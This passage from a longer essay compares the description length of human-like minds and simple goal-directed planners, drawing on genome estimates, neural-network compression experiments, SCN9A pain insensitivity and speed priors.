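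The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain then develops through interactions between cells. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. When Kurzweil replied, Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, added that measuring a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of a process if later steps add information. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor does not imply that operating systems and computer games must be short.

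Each of them is right about part of the same sum. Let $G$ be the genome, $D$ the machinery that reads it (a fertilised egg, and the chemistry that governs it) and $E$ the surroundings in which the child grows up. Then, for a human-like agent $h$,

$$K(h) \le K(G) + K(D) + K(E) + c$$

where $c$ is the short program that puts them together. Kurzweil is right that $G$ is small and that a small $G$ can lead to an intricate brain. Myers is right that Kurzweil left out $D$ and $E$. If we sent the human genome to aliens who had never seen a cell, they could do nothing with it until we also described an egg.

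Some of Myers's examples, though, concern the difficulty of computation, which $K$ does not count. He describes RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long. Nobody can work out what it does from its sequence, so biologists had to discover its role by experiment. But if chemistry determines how the protein folds and what it binds to, a simulation that includes the chemistry will reproduce RHEB's behaviour without any extra code for it.

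Myers also says that each pyramidal neuron in the cortex is unique, that the genome does not specify the differences, and that a brain whose pyramidal neurons were identical would not work. This is a good objection to copying a particular brain, but it matters less for a human-like brain in general. If any typical set of differences would work, a program can generate one from the digits of π, which adds very little to the program's length.

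A processor runs a game only because somebody wrote the game, and a brain similarly depends on experience. Kurzweil accepted this. Ganapati reports him as saying that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until it had been trained, and in his reply to Myers he limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that sides mostly with Myers, argues that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language.

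So $E$ is never zero, but it may be small. Children grow up with recognisably human minds in deserts and in tower blocks, so a description of a human-like mind can supply any suitable surroundings, with light, gravity and things to handle, rather than record those of an actual child. Speech is harder to supply because children learn it from other people, so the description would have to include speakers or some way of generating them.

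Neither Kurzweil nor Myers put a number on $D$ or $E$. If the two together took as many bits as the genome, the total would be 12.4 billion bits, about one 300,000th of the length of Zador's list. For the description to be as long as the list, $D$ and $E$ together would have to be hundreds of thousands of times as long as the genome.

### Networks that grow from a smaller network

Zador and three colleagues used artificial neural networks to test whether a short set of rules can produce wiring that does anything as useful as seeing or walking. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), a large network performs a task and a much smaller one plays the part of the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons sets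 all the connection strengths in the large network.

They began by training the large network for a few steps. Next they adjusted the small network until it roughly reproduced the resulting connections, used it to generate a new large network, and trained that one in turn. For a task in which the network had to recognise handwritten digits, they went round this loop 500 times. They then measured how well the large network performed as soon as the small one had generated it, with no further training:

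| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to fully trained | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to fully trained | – |

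Guessing would score 10% on both the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, its score fell to that level, so the small network had captured more than the overall mix of strong and weak connections.

These results show that a network can work well and have a short description. They don't show that every good network has one, because the procedure searched for networks that were both compressible and good. This makes the procedure a reasonable model of evolution, which could keep only innate wiring that a genome could produce. Part of the compression may also come from redundant parameters in the large networks. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that pruning, a standard technique, can remove 90% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of accuracy.

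A genome that specified the whole human brain would need a ratio of about 600,000, far higher than any in the table. The networks in the experiment had at most a few million parameters and performed one task each. The ratio might improve with size, because labels that distinguish $N$ neurons need only $\log_2 N$ binary digits. The smallest possible genome network therefore grows roughly with $\log N$, while the number of connections it has to specify grows much faster. It is not known whether a network could reach such a ratio and still do everything a brain does.

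The rules that the small networks found were sometimes useful for other tasks. A network generated from the rules for photographs learned to read house numbers as fast as one that started with the full set of trained connections, although the rules had 92 times fewer parameters. But the rules for handwritten digits slowed down learning to recognise clothes a little.

### The laws of physics plus an address

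An even shorter description may be possible, because a collection can be simpler than its members. A program can print every string of 1,000 decimal digits by counting, and apart from the counting loop it only needs to contain the number 1,000, which takes 10 bits. A typical string has no pattern to exploit, so singling it out takes about 3,322 bits. *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* makes the same comparison between a single large integer and the set of all integers. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) applies it to physics, where the set of all solutions to Einstein's field equations is simpler than any specific solution.

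A human mind might have a very short description if it can be described through the laws of physics that produce it. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay about what Kolmogorov complexity measures, supposes for illustration that these laws take 500 bits to write out. A program that simulates the whole universe, including every planet and everyone who ever lives, is then about 500 bits long. Describing the Earth alone takes more bits, because the program must also specify where the Earth is.

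Suppose first that the laws and a simple starting state lead to only one possible history. If that history contains $10^{24}$ planets, picking one takes 80 bits. The essay mentions an estimate that $10^{44}$ creatures have lived on Earth, and picking one of those takes 147 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or $8 \times 10^{60}$ units of the Planck time, the smallest interval that physicists usually consider, so picking a moment takes 203 bits. With the 500 bits for physics, the total is 930 bits, about as many as in 116 typed characters. This description would specify a particular person with all their memories, which the genome leaves out, because the simulation also generates their experiences.

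The program would also need a rule for translating the simulated positions of particles into a policy. The rule would have to determine where the agent's body ends and which events count as its observations and actions. Nobody knows how long it would be. Marcus Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of everything in physics is similarly incomplete until it specifies where the observer is. He says scientists should look for the smallest total length of the theory and the description of the observer's location.

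### When the address is as long as the mind

The figure of 930 bits depends on there being only one possible history. If chance plays a part, the program has to contain the outcome of every chance event that matters, or else generate all the outcomes and specify which one is real. Both methods take the same amount of information. A tiny program can print every possible record of a million coin flips, but identifying the real one takes a million bits. *Complexity and Intelligence* concludes that if all the quantum branches exist side by side, finding the Earth among them takes about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. Starting from the laws of physics would then not make the description any shorter.

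*Is the Universe Really So Simple?* asks whether science deals with the information in the universe as a whole, which may be small, or with the information an observer perceives within one branch. Anyone describing a particular person needs the second kind.

The extreme case is the program that prints every finite string, where giving a string's address in the output is no shorter than writing out the string itself. Hutter points out that the output would include a complete record of our universe, if such a record is finite, and calls this theory of everything "a theory of nothing".

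Specifying a time can also take many bits. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Charles Bennett (2018) considers a system that follows simple rules and keeps running long after it has reached equilibrium and its structure has dissolved into disorder. If the system's state takes $n$ bits to write down, there are about $2^n$ possible states, and the system may need about that many steps to return to an earlier one. A program that simulates the system to recreate its state at a typical moment in that span must specify the exact number of steps to run, which itself takes about $n$ bits. The program is then no shorter than what Bennett calls a "print program", which contains a verbatim copy of the state and outputs it.

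Bennett's argument applies to systems that have run for an enormously long time. Before equilibrium, the number of steps is small, and simulating the real history is still the shortest way to specify the state. Our universe is young in this sense, which is why specifying the moment took only 203 bits. If the universe lasts long past equilibrium, random fluctuations may occasionally produce more human brains, whose addresses would be enormous. These don't affect $K$, which depends only on the shortest description, and an early brain provides a shorter one. In a universe like ours, the largest part of an address's length comes from chance.

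Chance events add more to the length of a description when its target is more specific. To describe one actual person, the program has to specify the accidents that led to that person, including which sperm reached which egg. To describe some human-like mind, no matter which, it can leave nearly all of these unspecified and run the physics until a creature passes a test. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the highest-scoring one. The winner may be extremely intricate, but describing it takes no more than the code for the tournament and the scoring rule. If someone made a few million random changes during the run, the description would have to include them. Zador gives a rule of the same kind for artificial networks: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it best.

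A test is a cheap address only if it is short. "Makes tools and uses language" might stop the program at a creature with nothing like our drives, while a test that spelled out hunger, shame and friendship would be a parts list again. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the tool-making, language-using species that physics produces are human-like. The program can then list the species that pass the short test, and a human-like one should turn up after about $1/f$ of them. Naming its place in the list takes about

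$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f} \text{ bits}$$

The length of the description depends on how reliably evolution produces human-like minds, which we can judge from only one planet. If one species in a thousand is human-like, picking one out takes only about 10 bits, but it could take millions if evolution almost never produces a mind like ours.

### What this does to the simple agent's lead

Suppose a planner with one goal takes 10,000 bits to describe, including the rule that connects its goal to the world. The description of the human-like agent is then $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits longer if it is Zador's list, and roughly $10^{10}$ bits longer if it is a genome with a similar allowance for the egg and the surroundings. If physics and an address took only 930 bits, plus a short rule for reading off the policy, the human-like agent would have a shorter description than the planner.

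Each of these figures is at best an upper bound on $K(h)$. The number of synapses is therefore the wrong number to use in arguing for simple agents, since using the genome instead makes the gap in description length between simple and human-like agents hundreds of thousands of times smaller. A gap remains, though, and the 930-bit figure rests on assumptions about physics that may be false.

The shortcut through physics also works for the simple agent. If engineers somewhere in the same universe build a machine whose only goal is to collect gold coins, the same laws and an address describe that machine too, and we can use either this description or the direct one, whichever is shorter. When both agents are described through physics, the 500 bits for the laws cancel out, and so does the rule for reading a policy off the particles if one rule works for both. The difference in description length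 then comes from their addresses, and depends on how often the universe produces each kind of agent and how easy it is to find. A coin-collecting machine might be harder to find than a person if it only ever appears after a species like ours has evolved and decided to build it, but it might be easier to find if it went on to fill a galaxy with copies of itself.

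## Whether removing a faculty is more complex than leaving it out

People often define the minds they argue about by what those minds lack, such as pain, empathy or morality. A mind can lack a faculty by removal, where the faculty is taken out of a design that had it, or by omission, where the design never included it. Removal may seem to give the more complex result, because it appears to require describing a whole human being and then adding an instruction to leave something out. On this view, a mind without most human faculties would need a very long list of exclusions and would be correspondingly improbable.

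Under the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, removing a faculty and leaving it out are equally complex if they lead to the same program. Grünwald and Vitányi accept any program that prints an object and then halts as a description of it, so how the object was originally made doesn't affect its complexity. If one cook copies out a recipe without its walnuts, and another writes a recipe that never had them, the two recipes are equally complex as long as their words are the same.

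Removing a faculty gives a more complex program than omitting it if the removal leaves something behind, such as an exception, a switch that is always off, or a part that no longer does anything. If 300 bits of code for pain stay in an agent behind a switch that never turns on, the program is up to 300 bits longer than it needs to be. But its policy, the complete rule for what it does after any history, is the same as if the code were gone. The shortest program for that policy leaves the code out, so unused parts make a particular mechanism more complex without affecting the complexity of its behaviour.

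Removal is also more complex if we count the procedure as well as the result. Let $H$ be an agent with a faculty $F$, and $H_{-F}$ the agent without it. A history in which someone builds $H$ and then turns it into $H_{-F}$ contains both agents, so describing it takes at least about $K(H)$ bits, however simple $H_{-F}$ is on its own. This matters when estimating how likely a particular process is to produce $H_{-F}$. But the added complexity belongs to the process, and the finished agent can be much simpler than $H$.

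### How taking things away can lengthen a description

Removal can make the finished object itself more complex. Consider a rule that accepts or rejects strings of 20 bits, of which there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. "Accept every 20-bit string" is a very short program. If we now exclude 1,000 strings picked at random, the program has to specify which ones. The number of possible choices is a binomial coefficient, and its logarithm gives the number of bits:

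$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}048{,}576}{1{,}000} \approx 1{,}000 \times 20 - \log_2(1{,}000!) \approx 20{,}000 - 8{,}530 = 11{,}470$$

Listing the strings one after another would take 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. Their order doesn't matter, which saves about 8,530 bits. As with the record of a million coin flips, almost certainly no program does much better. The new rule accepts fewer strings than the old one, but its description is about 11,500 bits longer.

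The cost comes from the arbitrary choice of strings and has little to do with how many the rule excludes:

| Strings excluded | Approximate bits needed to specify them |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first 1,000 in numerical order | 10 |
| Every string that ends in 0 | a few |
| 1,000 at random | 11,470 |
| Half of them, at random | 1,048,570 |
| All except one, at random | 20 |
| All | 0 |

As we exclude more random strings, the description gets longer until half of them are gone, and then it gets shorter again.

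An agent that lacks a faculty completely can often be described briefly, while one that lacks it only in certain cases may need a long description. For example, an agent that feels empathy for everyone except 1,000 people picked at random from eight billion needs a list of about 24,400 bits to specify the exceptions. An agent that feels empathy for nobody needs no list. One that feels empathy only for its relatives needs a rule for recognising them, which could be fairly short.

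### Limits on what an edit can do

If we know how to turn $H$ into $H_{-F}$, we can put an upper limit on the complexity of the result:

$$K(H_{-F}) \le K(H) + K(\text{edit}\,|\,H) + c$$

The right-hand side is the length of a program that generates $H$, makes the edit and prints what is left. The edit's length is conditional on $H$ because its instructions can refer to parts of $H$, as in "delete lines 40 to 60". The constant $c$ covers the code that carries out the instructions.

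The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit. Some other edit would put the faculty back, so $K(H)$ can be at most $K(H_{-F})$ plus the length of that restoring edit and a constant. Rearranged,

$$K(H_{-F}) \ge K(H) - K(\text{restoring edit}\,|\,H_{-F}) - c$$

Deleting a faculty can take a much shorter edit than restoring it. Suppose $H$ is a million-bit program that cannot be shortened, and the faculty is a single stretch of 50,000 bits. To delete the stretch, we specify where it starts and ends, which takes 20 bits each. To restore it, we must supply all 50,000 bits. Ignoring constants, $K(H_{-F})$ must then lie between 950,000 and 1,000,040 bits. Here it is at the bottom of the range, because the remaining program is 950,000 bits long.

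With the 20-bit strings, the asymmetry is reversed. Excluding 1,000 random strings takes a long edit, while restoring them takes only "accept everything", so the removal increases complexity. Knowing that someone removed a faculty therefore doesn't tell us whether the result is simpler or more complex than the original.

There is also a limit on the supposed list of exclusions. For any agent $A$,

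$$K(A\,|\,H) \le K(A) + c$$

because a program that receives a description of a human being can ignore it and build $A$ from scratch. If a coin-collecting planner takes 10,000 bits from scratch, then describing it as a human being with changes never needs more than about 10,000 bits, however many faculties it lacks.

### A toy agent with and without pain

An invented agent shows how these limits apply when several faculties depend on the same parts. Its planner predicts the results of each action and takes the action with the highest total score. Three drives supply the scores. Hunger adds points for food, pain deducts points for injuries to the agent's own body, and empathy deducts points when another creature cries out or limps. Suppose the planner takes 2,000 bits, hunger 200, pain 300, empathy 250, and the code that joins them 50, for a total of 2,800 bits, and that no shorter program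 would do the same job.

The drives share the planner, so each of them adds only a few hundred bits. Three separate agents with one drive each would need three planners. Because the drives share it, deleting the planner to stop the agent from avoiding injury would also stop it from looking for food. We can instead delete the 300 bits for pain. The planner then adds up the scores from the other two drives as before, and the remaining 2,500 bits are exactly what a designer would have written for an agent with only hunger and empathy.

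Now suppose the agent has no separate drives for pain and empathy. Instead, a single rule of 320 bits finds every body in view, including the agent's own, and deducts points for any injury to it. This agent takes 2,570 bits, fewer than before, because one rule does the work of two. But the rule has no part that is only about the agent's own pain. To remove pain and keep the concern for others, we have to add an exception such as "unless the body is mine". If this takes 20 bits, the agent without pain is longer than the agent with it:

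| What the agent has | Separate drives | One rule for all bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, pain and empathy | 2,800 bits | 2,570 bits |
| Hunger and empathy | 2,500 bits | 2,590 bits |
| Hunger only | 2,250 bits | 2,250 bits |

A designer who left out pain from the start but wanted exactly the same concern for others would also need the 2,590-bit program. A designer who had never thought about pain would probably write the 250-bit drive that responds to cries and limps. That agent is 90 bits shorter, but it would walk past somebody who was badly hurt and lying still. "The same agent without pain" can therefore refer to several programs with different policies, and much of the apparent difference between removal and omission comes from comparing two of these programs.

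Both designs in the bottom row result in the same program. Removing pain and empathy leaves a planner with one drive, which is a simple agent. Its complexity is 2,250 bits whether somebody wrote it directly or made it by removing parts of a larger program.

### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born without the ability to feel pain. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, began with a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house. They then examined six children from three other families in the region who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections that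 nobody noticed until later. Their intelligence was normal, and they could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure.

The researchers compared genetic markers across the families and found one region of the genome, containing about 50 genes, where all six children had inherited matching copies from both parents. Within it, the gene SCN9A had a different mutation in each family. SCN9A codes for a sodium channel, a protein that helps nerve cells pass on electrical signals by letting sodium ions in. Two of the mutations replaced a single letter of DNA and the third deleted one, and all three shortened the protein. To test the effect, the researchers put normal and mutant versions of the gene into human kidney cells. The normal version produced a strong sodium current, while the mutant versions produced no more than the background level. Cox and colleagues were surprised that losing one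 gene could abolish pain, given how many pathways are involved in it.

We can estimate the length of this edit. The genome has about 3.1 billion positions, and a substitution can put any of three other letters at each of them, so there are about 9.3 billion possible substitutions. Picking one takes

$$\log_2(3 \times 3.1 \times 10^9) \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

The six children had the same mutation in both copies of the gene, so we only need to specify it once and add an instruction to apply it to both. By the edit bound, a child without pain is at most about 33 bits, plus a constant, more complex than the same child with pain. This is a tiny addition to a genome that can hold 6.2 billion bits. Siblings normally differ at far more than one position.

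Even 33 bits may be more than necessary. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports over 30 known variants that abolish pain. If any of 30 substitutions would work, a program that can use whichever comes first in a list of possible edits needs about five fewer bits. If the description already includes the parents' genomes, two bits are enough, because each parent carried one working and one faulty copy, giving each child a one-in-four chance of inheriting two faulty ones.

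A child without pain could also be simpler. The protein is nearly 2,000 amino acids long, and the DNA that codes for it can hold about 12,000 bits. A description of only the working parts of a genome could leave out the broken gene. That would probably shorten the description by much less than 12,000 bits, because mammals have nine genes for closely related channels, and a program could describe one by how it differs from another. So losing the gene adds very little to a person's complexity, and may add none.

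A child who feels no pain is enormously more complex than the 2,500-bit toy agent that feels none, at least if we describe the child through a genome. This difference comes from everything else that makes up a human being, not from the removal of pain, since a child who does feel pain is also far more complex than the toy agent.

The length of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes. Other mutations in SCN9A, which can be as short as those that abolish pain, make the channel too active and cause attacks of extreme pain.

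### An unclean cut

Losing SCN9A takes away the sense of smell as well as pain, although Cox and colleagues reported that the children's other senses were intact. Weiss, Pyrski and colleagues (2011), in *Loss-of-function mutations in sodium channel Nav1.7 cause anosmia*, tested the sense of smell in three adults who had never felt pain because they had no working copy of the gene. One could not detect any of the 40 smells in a standard test. The other two were siblings, who sniffed pads soaked in vinegar, orange, mint, perfume and coffee alongside their parents. The parents identified every smell, and the siblings smelled nothing. None of the three had ever complained of being unable to smell.

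The nerve cells that detect odours use the same channel. When Weiss and colleagues bred mice that lacked it in those cells, the cells still reacted to odours but did not pass the signal on to the brain. The mice did not avoid the smell of a fox, and mothers did not fetch their pups back to the nest. One gene serves both pain and smell, just as the toy agent uses one rule for its own body and everybody else's. An edit that abolished pain but left smell intact would have to be more specific, for example by disabling the channel only in the nerve cells that detect injuries, and would take more bits than changing one letter.

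Much of the machinery for pain seems to remain after the gene is lost. In *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021) recorded from the nerve cells that respond to injury in mice without the channel, and found that most still fired in response to heat or pressure. The body's own opioids were suppressing the signal in the spinal cord. Injecting naloxone, which blocks opioids, into the spine reversed about three quarters of the mice's insensitivity to heat. Naloxone also increased sensitivity to pain in two of the three people without the channel who have tried it. It did not restore the lost signals in the mice's smell pathway.

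In people, the remaining machinery may be less complete. According to *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, pain-sensing cells grown from patients' tissue are harder to excite than normal ones, and some patients have lost the function of an entire class of pain fibres. Still, in at least some people, losing SCN9A leaves behind something like a largely unused faculty that has been switched off. Naloxone could not do the same for an agent designed without pain, because the agent would have no suppressed signal to release.

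### When a faculty can come out on its own

Some parts of a system cannot be removed without stopping it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, compares the parts of the mind to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body rather than serving one particular task, such as chasing prey. Without a heart, a person dies rather than just becoming slower or less specialised. Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence consists largely of subsystems that depend on each other in this way.

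People can survive without feeling pain, though often with serious injuries, so pain is less vital than the heart. Other faculties have uses that their names don't suggest. Yudkowsky cites evidence from patients with brain damage that the machinery for recognising faces may also let people develop very fine visual expertise of other kinds. A designer might leave that machinery out of an artificial mind because it seems useful only to a social animal. Yudkowsky warns that designers who tidy up the human mind may leave out something important without replacing it. The resulting program would be shorter, but it might lose the abilities that made the original worth describing.

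His account of evolution helps to explain why changing one letter can abolish a complex faculty. Suppose that an eye needs five genes and that each is present in only 20% of a population, independently of the others. Then only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Natural selection can't build on such rare combinations, so complex organs and faculties tend to be the same throughout a species. Building an eye requires all five genes, but breaking any one of them removes it. The 33 bits for abolishing pain are therefore almost no guide to how many bits it would take to build it.

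Short descriptions also tend to make faculties harder to separate. If two faculties need the same component, the shortest program contains it once and both faculties use it. The toy agent with one rule for all bodies was shorter than the one with separate drives, but pain could not be removed from it without affecting the rest of the agent. A faculty, $F$, overlaps with the rest of an agent, $R$, to the extent that $K(F\,|\,R)$ is smaller than $K(F)$. Grünwald and Vitányi call this overlap mutual information.

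Two parts can share much of their description without depending on each other to work. We can infer nearly everything about a person's right hand from the left one, yet the person can lose either and keep the other. Parts can also depend on each other when their descriptions share little. A brain dies without a heart, even though we can learn little about the brain's wiring by studying the heart. To predict what removing a part would do, we need to know how the parts interact, which we can't work out from description lengths alone.

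The philosopher Aaron Sloman doubts that many mental faculties are separate parts. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he argues that our words for mental states presuppose a particular architecture. He describes the human mind as having three layers. A reactive layer responds automatically to triggers, a deliberative layer considers what would happen if the agent took different actions, and a third layer monitors and redirects the other two. Some kinds of fear need only the reactive layer. Apprehension and relief also need the deliberative layer, because they are about things that might happen or might have happened. Grief, infatuation and humiliation need all three, because they involve partly losing control of one's thoughts.

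If Sloman is right, grief has no block of code that we could delete. It happens when the layer that controls attention fails to keep out certain thoughts. Deleting that layer would abolish grief, but also humiliation, infatuation and self-control. To abolish only grief, we might have to add something, such as a stronger filter for thoughts about the dead, which would make the agent's description longer.

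Sloman also points out that two components of a software system can each contain the other, which is impossible for physical objects. An instruction to remove one of these components does not specify what should remain.

He says that if a computer has no file manager, we cannot ask how efficiently its file manager works. Similarly, an insect with only a reactive layer has no gap where humiliation would otherwise be. We notice that humiliation is absent only because we started from a human being. A description of the insect doesn't need to mention humiliation, so leaving it out adds no bits.

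### A human without morality and an agent built without it

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization* is about leaving out parts whose importance designers overlook. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* is about a related mistake. In an old science fiction programme he describes, a spaceship captain finds a lever that makes a captured alien ship dematerialise. He detaches the lever and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. In reality it would do nothing without the alien machinery. Yudkowsky says people make the captain's mistake when they expect kind parents to be enough to make an AI grow up kind. A kind upbringing works on children because evolution has given them machinery that responds to it. We notice differences in upbringing but overlook this machinery because every child has it.

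The phrase "without morality" can lead to the same mistake, which is to assume that an agent built without morality would resemble a ruthless human. The moral and immoral people we meet differ in a few visible ways but are otherwise nearly alike, so it is easy to mistake morality for a small component that could be removed from any mind with roughly the same result.

Human morality has no known counterpart of SCN9A. A person's moral behaviour seems to draw on empathy, shame, anger at unfair treatment, an ability to predict how others will react, and rules learned from other people. Most of these have other uses. For example, we also predict other people's reactions when we bargain, and shame helps to protect a reputation. We could remove morality by adding an exception, so that the person still understands moral rules but gives them no weight, or by deleting the shared parts, which would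 probably damage friendship and cooperation too. The exception would make the description of the person slightly longer and the deletion would make it shorter, but either change would leave most of what makes the person human, including envy, pride, loneliness and a desire for revenge.

An agent whose designer never included morality need not resent insults or hold grudges. A planner that only wants gold coins will harm somebody when this brings in more coins, and otherwise has no reason to. Yudkowsky says that an AI with low status would come to hate those responsible and rebel only if something in its design produced that reaction, and he says the same about Agent Smith's look of disgust. A human without morality might hurt someone out of spite and lose money by it, which the planner would never do.

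The claim that amoral minds are simpler can therefore mean three things. If it compares people with and without morality, the difference in description length could be small and go in either direction, depending on what the edit removes. If it compares the coin collector with a version that also has moral goals, the amoral version is usually simpler by the length of those goals, which could be long, or very short if the planner's model of the world already contains the moral concepts and its goal only has to point to them. If it compares the coin collector with a person without morality, the difference is roughly that between a planner and a whole human being, and morality accounts for only part of it. We therefore have no reason to expect human-like minds to lack morality just because the coin collector has a short description, or to expect coin collectors to be rare just because ruthless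 people are.

Yudkowsky also argues that conditional traits are more complex than unconditional ones. Growing fur only in cold weather takes more genetic complexity than always growing it, because the animal also needs a way to detect cold and a connection from the detector to the fur. By the same reasoning, a mind that becomes kind only if its parents are kind needs a longer description than one that is always kind. This holds for fixed responses, but a planner can adapt to circumstances without a separate rule for each. The coin collector would put on a coat if freezing would cost it coins, and it would behave kindly towards people who paid it to do so.

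A badly treated child who grows up callous may still have the machinery that would have responded to kindness. The coin collector never had that machinery, and in Yudkowsky's example a paperclip maximiser with loving parents remains a paperclip maximiser. Even if the callous adult and the coin collector behaved the same way throughout their lives, they would have different policies, because a policy also covers histories that did not happen. In some of those histories, the child has kind parents and becomes a kind adult.

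## Whether counting computing time changes the ranking

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which makes the case for simple agents look questionable. The shortest planners tend to try everything, and they may be short only because they leave out whatever would let them finish in time, perhaps human faculties. People save time when they jump back from a snake, take a friend's advice or rent the first decent flat, and any agent that has to act in time may need similar habits.

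*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example of a short program that is too slow. A travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of towns. A few lines of code can list every route and keep the shortest, and an agent that plans like AIXI and knows the distances would do the same. But there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes through twenty towns and about $4 \times 10^{30}$ through thirty, and Hutter calls this kind of solution unacceptable in practice. A program that avoids checking every route would usually be longer, so we need to decide how many extra bits a faster program is worth.

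### Three ways to take time into account

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. If program $p$ takes $t(p,x)$ steps to print $x$, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's score. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore scores 20 bits, the same as a 20-bit program that finishes in one step.

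Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, changed his mind about whether time should count. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagined a Great Programmer who runs every possible universe and does not care how long it takes. The creatures inside would not notice a slow computer, because their own clocks would slow down with it. But in *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, the speed prior, gives less weight to anything that takes long to produce.

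*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bases the speed prior on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $\ell$ gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and has half the weight in the prior.

Length turns out to count twice in this prior. FAST gives a longer program fewer steps, and the prior then halves the program's weight again for every bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor, each program contributes

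$$\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

They propose a variant with $2^{-\ell(p)}$ in the numerator, which matches $Kt$. The variant gives the two programs in the example above equal weight, whereas Schmidhuber's version favours the shorter, slower one by about 1,000 to 1. Despite its name, his Speed Prior is therefore more favourable to short, slow programs than $Kt$ is.

Filan and colleagues also prove that, under their variant, strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute together have at most $1/t$ of the total probability. This limit is mild compared with the penalty for length, which gives a program that is a million bits long a starting weight of only $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

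Charles Bennett's logical depth uses time differently. *Complexity in the Universe* (Bennett, 1994) describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) defines an object as $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps could be compressed by at least $s$ bits. Any quick explanation of the object therefore has to contain $s$ bits of unexplained assumptions. A million ones and a million coin flips are both shallow, because the shortest program for each runs quickly. A fossil is deep, because it is only plausible as the result of a long evolution.

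Depth distinguishes the time it takes to make an agent from the time the agent takes to think. It does not convert time into bits or penalise anything. A human genome is presumably deep for the same reason as a fossil. The code of an exhaustive planner could be shallow even though it takes an extremely long time to run. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls objects "ambitious" if running them on a computer starts a long computation, and notes that they contain no evidence that anyone has ever carried it out.

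Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process can turn shallow objects into deep ones only with low probability. A fast process that starts from something simple is therefore unlikely to produce a human-like mind, though it might produce the code of a planner. But a fast process can produce deep objects if it has one to copy. A flask of sterile nutrients will not quickly become a bacterial culture by itself, but it will if somebody adds one bacterium. Similarly, people can produce additional human-like minds in much less time than evolution took to produce the first.

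### The price of trying everything

Suppose a planner can take 20 actions at each step, looks 100 steps ahead, and already has a program that predicts what its actions will do. It examines every sequence of actions before choosing the first. There are $20^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{130}$. If each takes one unit of time, the search adds

$$\log_2 20^{100} = 100 \times 4.32 \approx 432 \text{ bits}$$

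to the planner's $Kt$. If each sequence takes a million units instead, the search adds another 20 bits. (Levin defined $Kt$ for strings, so applying it to agents involves a choice. The figures here count the time for one decision, and counting a million decisions would also add only 20 bits.)

In the earlier comparison, the planner takes 10,000 bits and the human-like agent takes a million. Counting the search raises the planner's total to 10,432 bits, which is still almost 990,000 bits lower than the human-like agent's. If human faculties take millions of bits to specify, a logarithmic penalty for a search of this size is far too small to reverse the ranking. It could do so only if the two programs were within a few hundred bits of each other in length.

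The penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps the planner looks ahead, so a deeper search can make it large. At one action per second, 100 steps cover less than two minutes. The penalty would cancel the planner's lead of 990,000 bits at about 229,000 steps, which is still less than three days, whereas AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life.

The planner may also have to consider what it might observe after each action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a running time for this kind of search that multiplies the number of possible actions by the number of possible percepts at every step. If each percept is a camera image of a million bits, listing every possible image over 100 steps adds 100 million bits to $Kt$. Averaging over a billion randomly drawn images at each step would instead add about 3,400 bits in total, though the estimates would be slightly inaccurate. The planner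 could also store what it has worked out about a situation and reuse it when that situation recurs. Neither method takes much code, and $Kt$ depends on the best program, so the figure for exhaustive search is only an upper bound.

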